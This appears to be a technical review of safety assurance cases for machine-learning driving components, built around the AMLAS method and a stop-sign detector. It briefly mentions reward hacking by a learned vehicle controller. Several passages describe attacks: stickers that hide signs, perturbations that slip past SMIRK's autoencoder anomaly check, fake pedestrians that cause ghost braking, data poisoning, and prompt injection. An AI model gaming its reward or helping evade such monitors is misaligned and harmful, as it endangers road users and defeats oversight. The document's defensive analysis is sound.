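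Accuracy matters too, because label errors affect the test results as well as the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced three specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the specialists had agreed on through discussion.

The two AMLAS texts differ on whether verification data must be balanced and complete. Hawkins and colleagues require all three data sets to meet the data requirements. Paterson and colleagues (2025) exempt the verification data from balance and completeness because it should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. An author who follows the 2025 version should therefore specify which data sets DR4 and DR5 cover. Otherwise, the verification data will contradict G3.3. None of the four properties concerns whether someone has tampered with the data.

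### Stage 4: learning

G4.1 is the claim that the development of the model is sufficient. Its first branch, G4.2, is the claim that the chosen model satisfies the safety requirements on the internal test data. The evidence is the test results, and the author justifies why they are good enough. The second branch, G4.3, covers the development approach, with separate goals for the type of model, its parameters and the process. The evidence for all three is the development log, where the developers record their decisions and reasons.

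In the example, the developers choose YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an object detector that others have already used for autonomous driving. To save computation, they start with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck, reasoning that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. They train many candidates and find that several satisfy SR1 and SR2. They compare these on missed signs and false detections and pick a *Pareto optimal* model, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

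Checking SR1 and SR2 directly partly makes up for mAP's weakness as a translation. The evidence is still limited, because developers who test many models on the same images may pick one that happens to suit those images. The log also comes from the people whose decisions it is supposed to justify. A reason such as "this network worked in a truck" may be sound, but a reviewer would want a comparison of the two vehicles' cameras and roads before relying on it. The reused weights come from a model that someone else trained, so the argument also depends on their origin.

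### Stage 5: verification

The author fills in the verification pattern twice, once for each model requirement (MLR1 and MLR2). G5.1 is the claim that the model satisfies the requirement. Under it, G5.2 is the claim that verification is independent of development. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers, who might otherwise correct the model's response to particular images without fixing the general weakness.

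Strategy S5.1 offers a choice of testing, formal verification or both. The testing branch, G5.3, needs results showing that the model meets the requirement, a test platform representative of the one in the car (G5.6), and suitable test data. Hawkins and colleagues discuss the suitability of the data under G5.3 and leave the justification for it to the verification log. Paterson and colleagues make it a separate claim, G5.9, that the test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context, and they replace the log with a document that justifies the verification data.

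G5.9 is worth arguing separately. A detector can pass every test because the tests are easy, and someone who reads only the results will not notice. The word "intent" also helps, because the intent of MLR2 is that the car stops at signs in bad weather, and a thousand images of light drizzle would be poor evidence of that even if the detector got them all right.

The testers add images taken at the extremes of each range, and images of combinations of conditions that have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. If they cannot photograph a combination, they alter existing images to produce it.

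Fog gets extra attention because it is especially hard for the sensors on this car. The aim is for the detector to be at least as good as a highly competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a verification tool that Paterson helped develop, to measure how much fog the model can stand. The user describes fog with a number *ε*. For example, a simple description would mix each image *x* with a uniform grey *g*:

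*x*_ε = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εg*.

At *ε* = 0 the image is clear, and at *ε* = 1 it is solid grey. Formal verification can show that fog below some limit never changes the classification of any sample in the verification set. In the article's illustrative graph, the mAP falls as *ε* rises and drops below 0.90 when *ε* exceeds 0.5. If *ε* never exceeds 0.5 in normal operation, the author can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement for fog.

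This argument needs a further step, because fog on a road isn't measured in units of *ε*. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a limit has little value until someone translates it into terms meaningful in the application. They note that a user can learn very little about images taken in rain from a proof covering pixel changes below 0.06. For the detector, whoever writes the argument would have to establish which *ε* corresponds to "high" fog in the table of conditions. A limit for fog alone is no evidence about fog combined with glare or damage, which MLR2 also covers.

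To support the formal branch, G5.4, the author must show that the proof succeeded (G5.7) and that the formal model is representative of the learned model and its environment (G5.8), and must justify the translation of the requirement into mathematics. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques do not scale to many of the networks that industry uses. Most of the support for MLR2 will probably have to come from testing.

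### Stage 6: deployment

G6.1 is the claim that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements once it is part of the system. The two versions of AMLAS support this claim quite differently.

The 2021 pattern covers integration and operation. For integration, the assurance-case author provides test results from operating scenarios, such as approaching a junction, and claims that any simulation represents the real system well enough. For operation, the author keeps a log of *erroneous behaviour*, which lists the wrong inputs and outputs that the system may have to handle. The author then claims that the system monitors for these errors (G6.8) and responds acceptably when they happen (G6.9). In one example, a system ignores the brief disappearance of a pedestrian it detected a few frames earlier, because a real person could not suddenly vanish.

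Paterson and colleagues replace this log with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor, the software libraries and the inputs that the model is likely to receive. Their pattern has three branches:

- Differences between the assumed and actual hardware or software do no harm, on the evidence of a validation report.
- Integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient, on the evidence of a test plan and its results.
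- A process that lasts for the component's whole life will deal with any violation of the assumptions.

Paterson and colleagues offer the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. Engineers can at best use a list of assumptions to decide what to monitor. Whoever writes the assurance case still needs evidence that the monitoring will detect a violated assumption, and that the car or its maker will respond in time.

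In the example, the car has the computer the developers expected, but it runs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version of the TensorFlow library they used for training. Converting the model to TensorFlow Lite reduces the precision of its weights, which may make the detector less accurate. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware to show that the detector still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

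### What the texts contain about attackers

Neither text includes a threat model or a goal about withstanding an attack. The few passages relevant to attackers cover robustness, security requirements, erroneous inputs and the choice of verification data.

Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data, such as those caused by flooded roads or sensor failure. Paterson and colleagues keep the definition and expect experts to choose ranges that cover the situations likely to arise. A stop sign with a few stickers might count as similar, so the definition does not exclude attacks, but it doesn't require a search for the worst change within a range. The table of conditions includes 10% obscuration, which a team could test with leaves, snow and mud in random places, whereas an attacker who can cover 10% of a sign will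 choose both the place and the pattern.

Hawkins and colleagues would include a security requirement only if the behaviour it describes influences "the safety criticality of the ML output". A requirement that nobody can hide a stop sign from the detector clearly qualifies, because a hidden sign can cause a collision. A requirement to keep the training images confidential probably does not. Paterson and colleagues also limit AMLAS to requirements that affect operational safety, but they no longer mention security, and their example of a requirement outside that limit is the model's energy use.

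The 2021 guidance comes closest to addressing attacks in stage 6, where Hawkins and colleagues name "adversarial behaviours" as one source of erroneous inputs, along with noise from other components and the complexity of the environment. Someone writing an assurance case from this guidance has to list such inputs in the erroneous behaviour log and argue that the system detects them and responds safely. But the guidance gives no example of an adversarial input and no method for finding one. The 2025 article omits both the phrase and the log. The writer could record "nobody has altered the signs" as a deployment assumption, but would then have to explain how the car would detect an altered sign.

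Finally, Paterson and colleagues recommend gathering verification data with an "adversarial mindset", within the intent of the system. In context, this means looking for realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail, as the testers do when they combine fog with low light. This is good testing practice, and it might reveal some of the weaknesses that an attacker would use. But the testers are choosing conditions that could arise naturally, not calculating changes to the input that would fool this particular model.

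The stated reason for this narrow scope is that AMLAS covers one component. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without standards for the wider system, and they expect domain experts or regulations to supply the system's safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues add that safety is a property of the whole system. They recommend combining AMLAS with ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, or with SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes SACE, which has eight stages, as sitting above AMLAS.

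The division is sensible for a question such as how many signs a car may miss, which nobody could answer by studying the detector alone. It works less well for attacks, because vehicle engineers may know that people tamper with road signs, but somebody has to attack the model to find out whether three stickers are enough to hide a sign from it. The vehicle engineers would have to pass down a requirement, and the model's testers report back what an attacker can do. AMLAS is iterative, so this exchange is possible, but neither text explains how to do it for attacks.

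### What the patterns leave open

The patterns contain several premises that the author has to support from elsewhere. If one of them is false, the claims above it lose their support, though they may still happen to be true. A problem in stage 5 first undermines the claim that the model meets one requirement (G5.1). It then undermines the claims that the model meets its performance or robustness requirements (G2.4 or G2.5), that it meets all its requirements (G2.2), and that its development satisfies the allocated safety requirements (G2.1), and finally it undermines G1.1.

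**Assumption A1.1** is that the system safety process has identified the requirements on the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave its support to the safety case for the whole system. If the assumption is false, G1.1 can still be true, because it covers only the requirements on the list. For example, if the engineers forgot no-entry signs, the detector could meet every listed requirement and the car could still drive the wrong way down a street. G1.1 would then no longer support the conclusion, in the car's safety case, that the car is safe. Likewise, a safety process that considers only accidents will produce no requirement about tampering.

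Paterson and colleagues describe a real case in which a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Hazards that the designers had not identified emerged during deployment. In one, the diagnosis was correct but the accompanying map marked too little of the tissue. The team had to go back to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

**The diamond under S2.2** lets an author add types of requirement other than performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues give interpretability as an example, and a security requirement for the stop-sign detector would fit here too. An author who adds none assumes that only performance and robustness matter for safety. If this assumption is false, G2.1 and G1.1 lose their support. If the missing requirement is on the model's list, G2.2 lacks support because the author has no argument that the model meets it. If the requirement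 isn't on the list, G2.2 may be true, but G2.3 is false because the translation of the safety requirements is incomplete.

**The diamond under S5.1** allows verification methods other than testing and formal proof. Leaving it empty implies that the chosen tests and proofs are enough for the requirement. For MLR2, a team might test a few hundred of the 1,728 combinations and miss one in which the detector fails. G5.1 and every claim in the chain up to G1.1 would then be false, even though every result in the case was correct.

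**G5.6** is the claim that the test platform is representative, one of two goals that Hawkins and colleagues say they do not develop further. The testers might run the original TensorFlow model on a workstation, while the car runs the converted one. If the two behave differently, the test results don't apply to the model in the car, and the testing branch no longer supports G5.1. The team can still notice this in Stage 6 if it repeats the tests on the car's hardware. Otherwise, nothing else in the patterns is likely to reveal the mistake.

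**G5.8**, that the formal model is representative of the learned model and its environment, is the other goal they leave undeveloped. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters light from headlamps, but the formula above greys every pixel equally. A proof about that formula could be mathematically correct and still provide little evidence about how the detector behaves on a foggy road. If G5.8 fails, tests may still support G5.1, because S5.1 requires only one kind of verification. But G5.1 has no support left if the author relied on the proof alone.

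The 2021 deployment pattern has a similar gap in **G6.7**, the claim that the component's behaviour in service satisfies the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a complete case needs evidence for this claim and refer the reader to other guidance. If G6.7 is false, the component is failing its safety requirements on the road, so G6.1 and G1.1 are also false, however good the evidence from earlier stages. For example, a year after the car goes on sale, somebody might publish a way to hide stop signs from the detector, and drivers would begin to encounter altered signs that no pre-release test had included.

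## What a completed AMLAS case and later patterns show

The gaps in a pattern are easier to judge after somebody has filled it in. Researchers and companies in Sweden did this for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and 185 GB of data. They believe nobody independent of the AMLAS team had applied the whole method before.

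### SMIRK and its requirements

SMIRK uses a radar and one forward-facing camera. When the radar detects an object and the software calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check that the object is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't in midair. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

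The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the requirements apply within 80 metres.

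In a hazard workshop, the team identified two ways the component could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also cause "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the driver can't counteract. The team therefore set two safety requirements. The component must identify pedestrians whenever a collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement has its own goal in the AMLAS argument, supported by the anomaly detector and the rules.

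### Data and test results

Scripts generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures, from a woman in business clothes to a construction worker, each appear in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The team divided the data by figure, so the detector trained on three adults and the cylinder, and the verification data contained only figures and shapes absent from its training data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification.

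| Requirement | Target | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images in range, including the few without a pedestrian, so they do not add up to 100%. The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

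The last row contains a discrepancy. Borg and colleagues list a requirement that allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, but they compare the results with a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, while the combination that SMIRK uses meets only the 3% limit. One of the numbers may be a mistake, but a reviewer can't accept the claim without knowing which limit is correct.

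The testers then ran the whole system through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. They chose these from 2,430 combinations to try to cover every pair of settings at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This test still counts as a pass because the requirement is only to brake when a collision is imminent. SMIRK ignored the geometric shapes in all 13 scenarios that contained them.

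### What the anomaly detector can support

The anomaly detector is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual. If *r*(*x*) is the reconstruction of an image *x* with *n* pixel values, SMIRK rejects the object when

*E*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *r*(*x*)ᵢ)² > 0.004.

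The team set this threshold so that the autoencoder would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. The outliers were all cylinders. The team also switched the check off for objects less than 10 metres away, where the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians.

On the verification data, the autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid that the YOLO detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. SMIRK needs the autoencoder because the YOLO detector alone produces twice as many false positives as the requirement allows. But the autoencoder also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it reduced false positives from 330 to 23 and increased misses from 210 to 2,972. On the earlier internal test data, it had added only 20 misses. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were in images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The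 autoencoder had apparently learned what three adults in ordinary clothes look like. SMIRK still braked for the worker in all four of his system tests.

These results are not evidence of how SMIRK would perform under attack. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the YOLO detector, the detector draws no box, so SMIRK never sends the image to the autoencoder. An attacker could also make a pedestrian look odd enough for the autoencoder to reject, and SMIRK would then leave the braking to the driver. One odd frame could be enough, because SMIRK permanently treats an object as anomalous after a single rejection.

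The autoencoder might help against someone who wants to cause ghost braking, but that person would choose an object that looks ordinary. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian, mounted on a board that the radar can detect, would resemble the training images, so an anomaly detector that works as intended should not flag it.

The same problem would arise if engineers added this autoencoder to the stop-sign detector. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes each by at most 8/255, about 0.03, so that the detector labels the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Even if the autoencoder reproduces none of the change, the change adds only about 0.03² ≈ 0.001 to *E*(*x*), provided it is unrelated to the existing errors. An image that started below 0.003 would stay under the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can also search for changes that fool the detector and keep *E*(*x*)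 low.

An anomaly detector may still make some attacks harder. To support that claim, testers would need to attack the anomaly detector and the main detector together, as in an adaptive evaluation. The tests with cubes and pyramids were not adaptive, because nobody had designed those objects to get past the autoencoder.

### Lessons from applying AMLAS

Borg and colleagues found AMLAS workable and compatible with ISO 21448. They used ISO 21448 to consider the whole system and AMLAS to determine what evidence to produce about the learned component. They produced 34 artefacts as evidence, and they conclude that even a system for an almost empty road needs a large safety case.

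Some of their other lessons concern evidence that is easy to misread:

- **Negative examples.** Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody scripts it, so the detector saw very few things that were not pedestrians. The team had to add cylinders to the training data before it could tell people from simple shapes.
- **False positives.** If the detector finds a real pedestrian but draws the box badly, the test counts a false positive, although braking would be correct. Team members who were new to object detection found this confusing.
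- **Choosing a model.** The score used to pick the best model includes decisions about what matters. The team replaced YOLOv5's default mixture of scores with a single average precision, because it is easier to interpret.
- **Radar.** Every pedestrian had the same simulated radar signature and every shape had another, simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

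The companies involved were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this threatens the validity of their work. Without that record, it would also be harder to trace who had access to a component if someone suspected tampering.

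### What SMIRK closes, assumes and excludes

Borg and colleagues discuss no security concerns and give security a low priority among SMIRK's quality goals, because ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. They used the autoencoder to detect outliers, though the software library that supplied it also includes methods for detecting adversarial inputs. They see good reasons to consider safety and cybersecurity together in cars and plan to use SMIRK in future studies of adversarial attacks.

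Evasion is therefore explicitly out of scope. Borg and colleagues never mention data poisoning. Their general exclusion of security concerns covers it, but nothing in the case suggests that they considered it separately.

Even so, the origin of the data is unusually clear. Anyone can rerun the scripts that generated the images and labels, and the team reviewed the code and checked a sample of the output by hand. They also trained the YOLO detector without pre-trained weights, so it could not have inherited a backdoor from them. An author could use these facts to support a claim that nobody tampered with the training data, but SMIRK's argument contains no such claim. That support would also depend on outside software, including the simulator that draws the images and the YOLOv5 code.

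RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the software, states two further assumptions in *SMIRK*, its description of the public code. One is that the surrounding development meets every requirement of ISO 26262. The other is that the developer's organisation can assure the safety of external tools, for which RISE provides no assurance. A research project can reasonably make these assumptions, but a carmaker would have to replace them with evidence.

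The SMIRK team dealt differently with each of the premises that AMLAS leaves open. The correctness of the safety requirements (A1.1) is still an assumption, supported by the hazard workshop. The team can easily support the claim that the test platform is representative, because SMIRK operates only in the simulator where they tested it. They needed no claim about a formal model, because they judged formal methods too immature for a model as complex as YOLOv5. The claim that the component will meet its requirements in operation is still a goal, but the written argument includes no evidence for it.

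### The earlier pedestrian-crossing case

The SMIRK team adapted many of its requirements from an example by researchers at Bosch and the University of York. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a car that must stop when someone is using a crossing. The researchers trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and checked the data and the model against 17 main requirements.

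Many of the requirements were not met. The videos showed no British crossings, fog or umbrellas, and most pedestrians were much closer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide whether to stop. Over a range of false-positive rates, the detector missed an average of 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. SMIRK's far better figures come from a simulator with one pedestrian and perfect weather, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform at a real crossing.

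Gauerhof and colleagues also treat attacks differently. One requirement calls for images that show the effects of system failures, such as a scratched lens. They judge it unmet partly because nobody had tested the detector with adversarial attacks. This at least records the missing test as a gap, though under an odd requirement, since lens wear is accidental. They propose identifying failures and adding matching images, which would not produce an attack. The SMIRK team kept a similar requirement but describes no images of such failures in its account of the data.

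Gauerhof and colleagues do not discuss poisoning, but they report finding no information on how JAAD's creators ensured that the labels were correct. Without that information, a developer would struggle to rule out careless or malicious labelling.

### Reinforcement learning replaces data sets with plans

A model that learns from its own actions creates much of its training data during training, so a developer can't check the complete data set beforehand. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the three data sets of stage 3 with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four data properties now apply to the simulator and the plans. Accuracy, for example, means that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's real dynamics.

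Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials and a separate verification team ran another 500, and both concluded that the vehicle met its requirements. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of these trials and spent an average of 23.48 time steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3 to revise the plans.

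The example illustrates the value of independent, targeted tests, but some of the evidence is weak. The developers measured a success rate of 60.2%, and in 1,000 trials chance alone can move such a figure by about three percentage points. The failure to meet the limit of 20 time steps is more certain than the earlier passes, because an average above 20 shows that some missions broke the limit, while an average below 20 can include missions that did.

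The verification team also used *model checking*, which calculates the probability of each outcome in a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team checked the right properties, but the error shows why AMLAS calls for authors to justify their translation of requirements into mathematics.

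Imrie and colleagues mention neither an attacker nor poisoned data. They do discuss *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Their example is a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. The fault lies in the reward the designers chose, so no opponent is involved. An author adding a claim about poisoning would have to consider who could alter the simulator, the reward or any stored data.

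### Instructions from passengers

Some recent driving systems accept instructions in ordinary language. One is SimLingo, a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, which takes camera images and text and produces driving actions and written explanations. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two new patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. A case needs both, because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first.

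Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation, so Yu and colleagues divide the argument by what the car is doing, listing nine situations such as overtaking, changing lanes and waiting at an intersection. They also add "safe events" to the usual hazard analysis, which record what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

They tested the patterns by building part of a safety case for SimLingo in CARLA, a driving simulator. This shows that the patterns can be filled in, but it is a weak test because they had derived the patterns largely from SimLingo. They report no new driving experiments, and their method has safety-case authors look for evidence in the system's existing documentation.

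Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions to future work and do not mention poisoning. The first pattern could still cover a plainly dangerous instruction from a malicious passenger, but it has no threat model, so it doesn't require anyone to search for wording that makes a dangerous instruction look safe. The context of the SimLingo case also states that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, which poorly describes people trying to cause a crash.

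### Claims about general-purpose AI

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, look beyond vehicles to generative models and AI agents. They argue that a conventional safety case depends on a specification and a stable design, but developers discover many of these systems' capabilities only after training. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may update the underlying model outside the system owner's control.

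Lee and colleagues classify claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based. They also distinguish five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and accept that the categories overlap. They combine these into templates and four patterns. The patterns cover evaluations that uncover new capabilities, comparisons with an existing system, updates after release, and thresholds for acceptable risk. They demonstrate the approach on an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. One case study can show that the approach is usable, but not that it leads to safer decisions.

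Comparing a system with an existing one is useful when nobody can say what a perfect system would do. But the stop-sign detector could match a careful human driver on ordinary roads and do worse on a sign with stickers designed to fool the detector, because a human would probably still recognise the sign.

Lee and colleagues do discuss attackers when explaining why AI needs a different approach. They name adversarial probing as one way developers discover failures. They also mention prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a model's input to change its behaviour. They trace the risks of these models partly to training on huge amounts of uncurated data, which is a broader concern than deliberate poisoning. They warn that two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim".

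| Work | Component | Evaluation | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Pedestrian detector with anomaly detector | Complete case, tested in a simulator | Excluded; attacks left to future studies | Not named; within the general exclusion of security |
| Gauerhof and colleagues | Pedestrian detector for crossings | Requirements checked against public data and a trained model | Missing attack test recorded as a gap | Not mentioned |
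| Imrie and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning vehicle controller | Simulated trials and model checking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Yu and colleagues | Vision-language-action driving system | Partial case for SimLingo | Adversarial instructions left to future work | Not mentioned |
| Lee and colleagues | AI systems in general | Case study of a tender-evaluation system | Adversarial probing and prompt injection named in the motivation | Uncurated training data named as a source of risk |

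## Adding an attacker to a safety argument

Most of the safety cases described so far assume that nobody is trying to cause harm. An author can remove that assumption by going through an existing case node by node, asking what an attacker could make false, and revising the case to account for attacks that could cause harm. The result is called a *security-informed safety case*.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) observe in *Security-Informed Safety* that adding an attacker to a safety argument leaves the hazards the same but may change the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident. An overdose from a drug pump is equally dangerous whether a software fault or a saboteur causes it, but a record of past faults is a poor guide to what a saboteur will do.

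### Going through a case node by node

Bloomfield and colleagues demonstrate the revision on an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the device, once deployed, delivers its service properly. Below it are claims that the device works now and that it will cope with future events. To support the first of these, the argument goes back from the user's training and the device's settings, through the supply chain, to an example of the device that somebody evaluated. The revision has four steps:

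1. Write out the existing case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Review how an attack could affect each claim.
3. Look for security controls, such as restrictions on access, that could support the affected claims.
4. Work out how those controls change the design, then repeat the review.

The last step is there because a security control can itself cause harm. For example, a password on an infusion pump could delay a nurse in an emergency.

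| Original claim | What an attacker could do | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | Varies with the attacker's aims and resources | Describe the attackers in the context; add claims that the device protects confidential information and doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems |
| The device will cope with future events | Cause events on purpose, and become more capable over time | Cover malicious events as well as benign ones; reconsider how long the equipment can stay in service |
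| The device has the right settings | Change the settings | Keep the claim, and support it with independent checks and restricted access |
| The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one | Alter or replace the device on the way | Keep the claim, and examine its support much more closely |
| The developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Tamper with development tools or evidence | Extend the claim from the product to its life cycle and the organisations involved |

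Two of these claims keep their wording but need new evidence, so a reviewer can't judge the revision by comparing the text of the two versions.

Confidentiality can affect safety. Bloomfield and colleagues add a claim about it partly because leaked details of a product can help someone attack it. For the stop-sign detector, a leaked copy of the model would let an attacker calculate which stickers hide a sign. Secrecy is weak protection, however, for a model in every car the maker sells.

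An attacker can also interfere with the evidence. Safety standards already call for developers to justify their trust in their tools, usually because a tool might contain a mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues add that an attacker could make a tool insert malicious code or leave problems out of its report.

The team does a risk assessment alongside the revision to decide which attackers to consider. It describes the system, identifies who might attack it, and does a preliminary analysis of the consequences. It then develops specific attack scenarios and concentrates on those that have large consequences or differ most from what the existing case covers. Bloomfield and colleagues based this process on experience with large infrastructure systems. But the device case is only an outline, and in 2013 they were still trying the method on a realistic system.

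### Checking independence again

Safety engineers often rely on several barriers, and they gain most when the barriers fail independently. Let *A* be the failure of the first barrier and *B* the failure of the second. Then

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*),

where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the probability that the second barrier fails when the first has failed. If each fails once in a thousand demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if one stolen password disables both, *P*(*B* | *A*) is close to 1 for the person who has it. *P*(*A*) is no longer a rate of accidental failure either, because the attacker chooses when to act. Bloomfield and colleagues accordingly expect security to undermine the independence of safety barriers.

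An author should make the same check on evidence. Two test reports from different teams may not be independent support for a claim. If both teams bought their labelled images from the same company, one dishonest employee there could falsify both results.

### The coffee-cup example

*Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, by Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University, applies a similar revision to a product with no software, a fast-food coffee cup. The original safety case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, so the rest of the case can concentrate on burns from coffee at 80 to 100°C. The researchers mark this assumption as invalid once somebody may intend harm, then look for the same problem at each lower level of the case.

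In the branch on storage before use, the original case claims that moisture, pressure and toxic substances cannot harm the stored cups, that the packages carry storage instructions, and that somebody checks the store weekly. All three claims depend on people doing the right thing. Bandur and colleagues first add security claims that access to the store is restricted and monitored, that the packages are protected from tampering, and that the people with access have been vetted.

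This covers the attacker but creates two groups of claims that partly duplicate each other, and people are less likely to notice how the groups interact. Bandur and colleagues therefore merge them. The first claim is now that the storage area prevents harm "by accident or malicious action". The instructions must be impossible to remove without leaving a trace, and at least two people must do the weekly check and sign a record that nobody can alter. The claims also refer to packages instead of individual cups, because the store has to protect the packages from tampering.

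Bandur and colleagues argue that a system able to cope with accidents may not be able to cope with attacks. For example, a cup's lid may be designed to stay on when someone knocks the cup over, but an attacker could damage the lid in a way the customer wouldn't notice.

The method depends on the quality of the original case, because an author can't revise an assumption that nobody wrote down. Bandur and colleagues also say that the method isn't a full security analysis and doesn't apply to parts of a case that only report a safety process, such as a hazard analysis that considered only accidents. The coffee cup example shows how to make the revision, but not how many attacks the method would miss, since nobody compared the results with a security specialist's.

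### Where to put the security argument

AMLAS excludes security from the component's case unless it affects safety. This keeps the case short and leaves matters such as customers' privacy to specialists. Bandur and colleagues offer some support for this limit, as they think it may be possible to protect a system's safety from malicious acts without a general cybersecurity analysis. But deciding what affects safety is difficult. An engineer who has never attacked a model might see no danger in publishing its weights, so a security specialist should help decide.

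Other researchers prefer to integrate security throughout the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety systems increasingly use ordinary commercial hardware, software and networks, and that their isolation from the outside world is often a myth. After revising the device case, they conclude that a significant part of such a case must address security explicitly. Integration also makes conflicts visible at the claim where they arise, such as the conflict between the pump's password and the nurse's need for quick access.

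The McMaster group had some success with this approach in 2018, when it built a case for wireless software updates for cars. The case treated safety and security equally and helped the group find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for protecting such updates. The researchers later came to doubt that the two should be treated equally, because malicious acts can bypass a system's safety measures. They now finish the safety argument first and then examine it with malicious intent in mind.

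A third approach is to keep separate safety and security arguments and manage the links between them. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, calls this *independent co-assurance*. The two teams use their own methods but agree on a common vocabulary and on synchronisation points, the stages at which they exchange information. They also record causal links between their findings. For an insulin pump, one such link might run from a software weakness to the hazard of a wrong dose.

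Johnson expects a single argument to be difficult to build because safety and security have different goals, styles of argument and appetites for risk. Security findings also change much faster than safety findings. With separate arguments, each team can work to its own timetable, but somebody still has to find the links between the arguments. Johnson acknowledges that this is hard, and claims only that case studies show the framework has "some utility".

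For the stop-sign detector, a mixture of these approaches seems best. The car can have a separate security argument covering its networks, keys and software updates. The claims about evasion and poisoning should go into the detector's own safety case, because most of the evidence for them comes from the model and its training data. The two arguments can be linked where they share concerns, such as who can replace the model in a car.

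### When a security update invalidates safety tests

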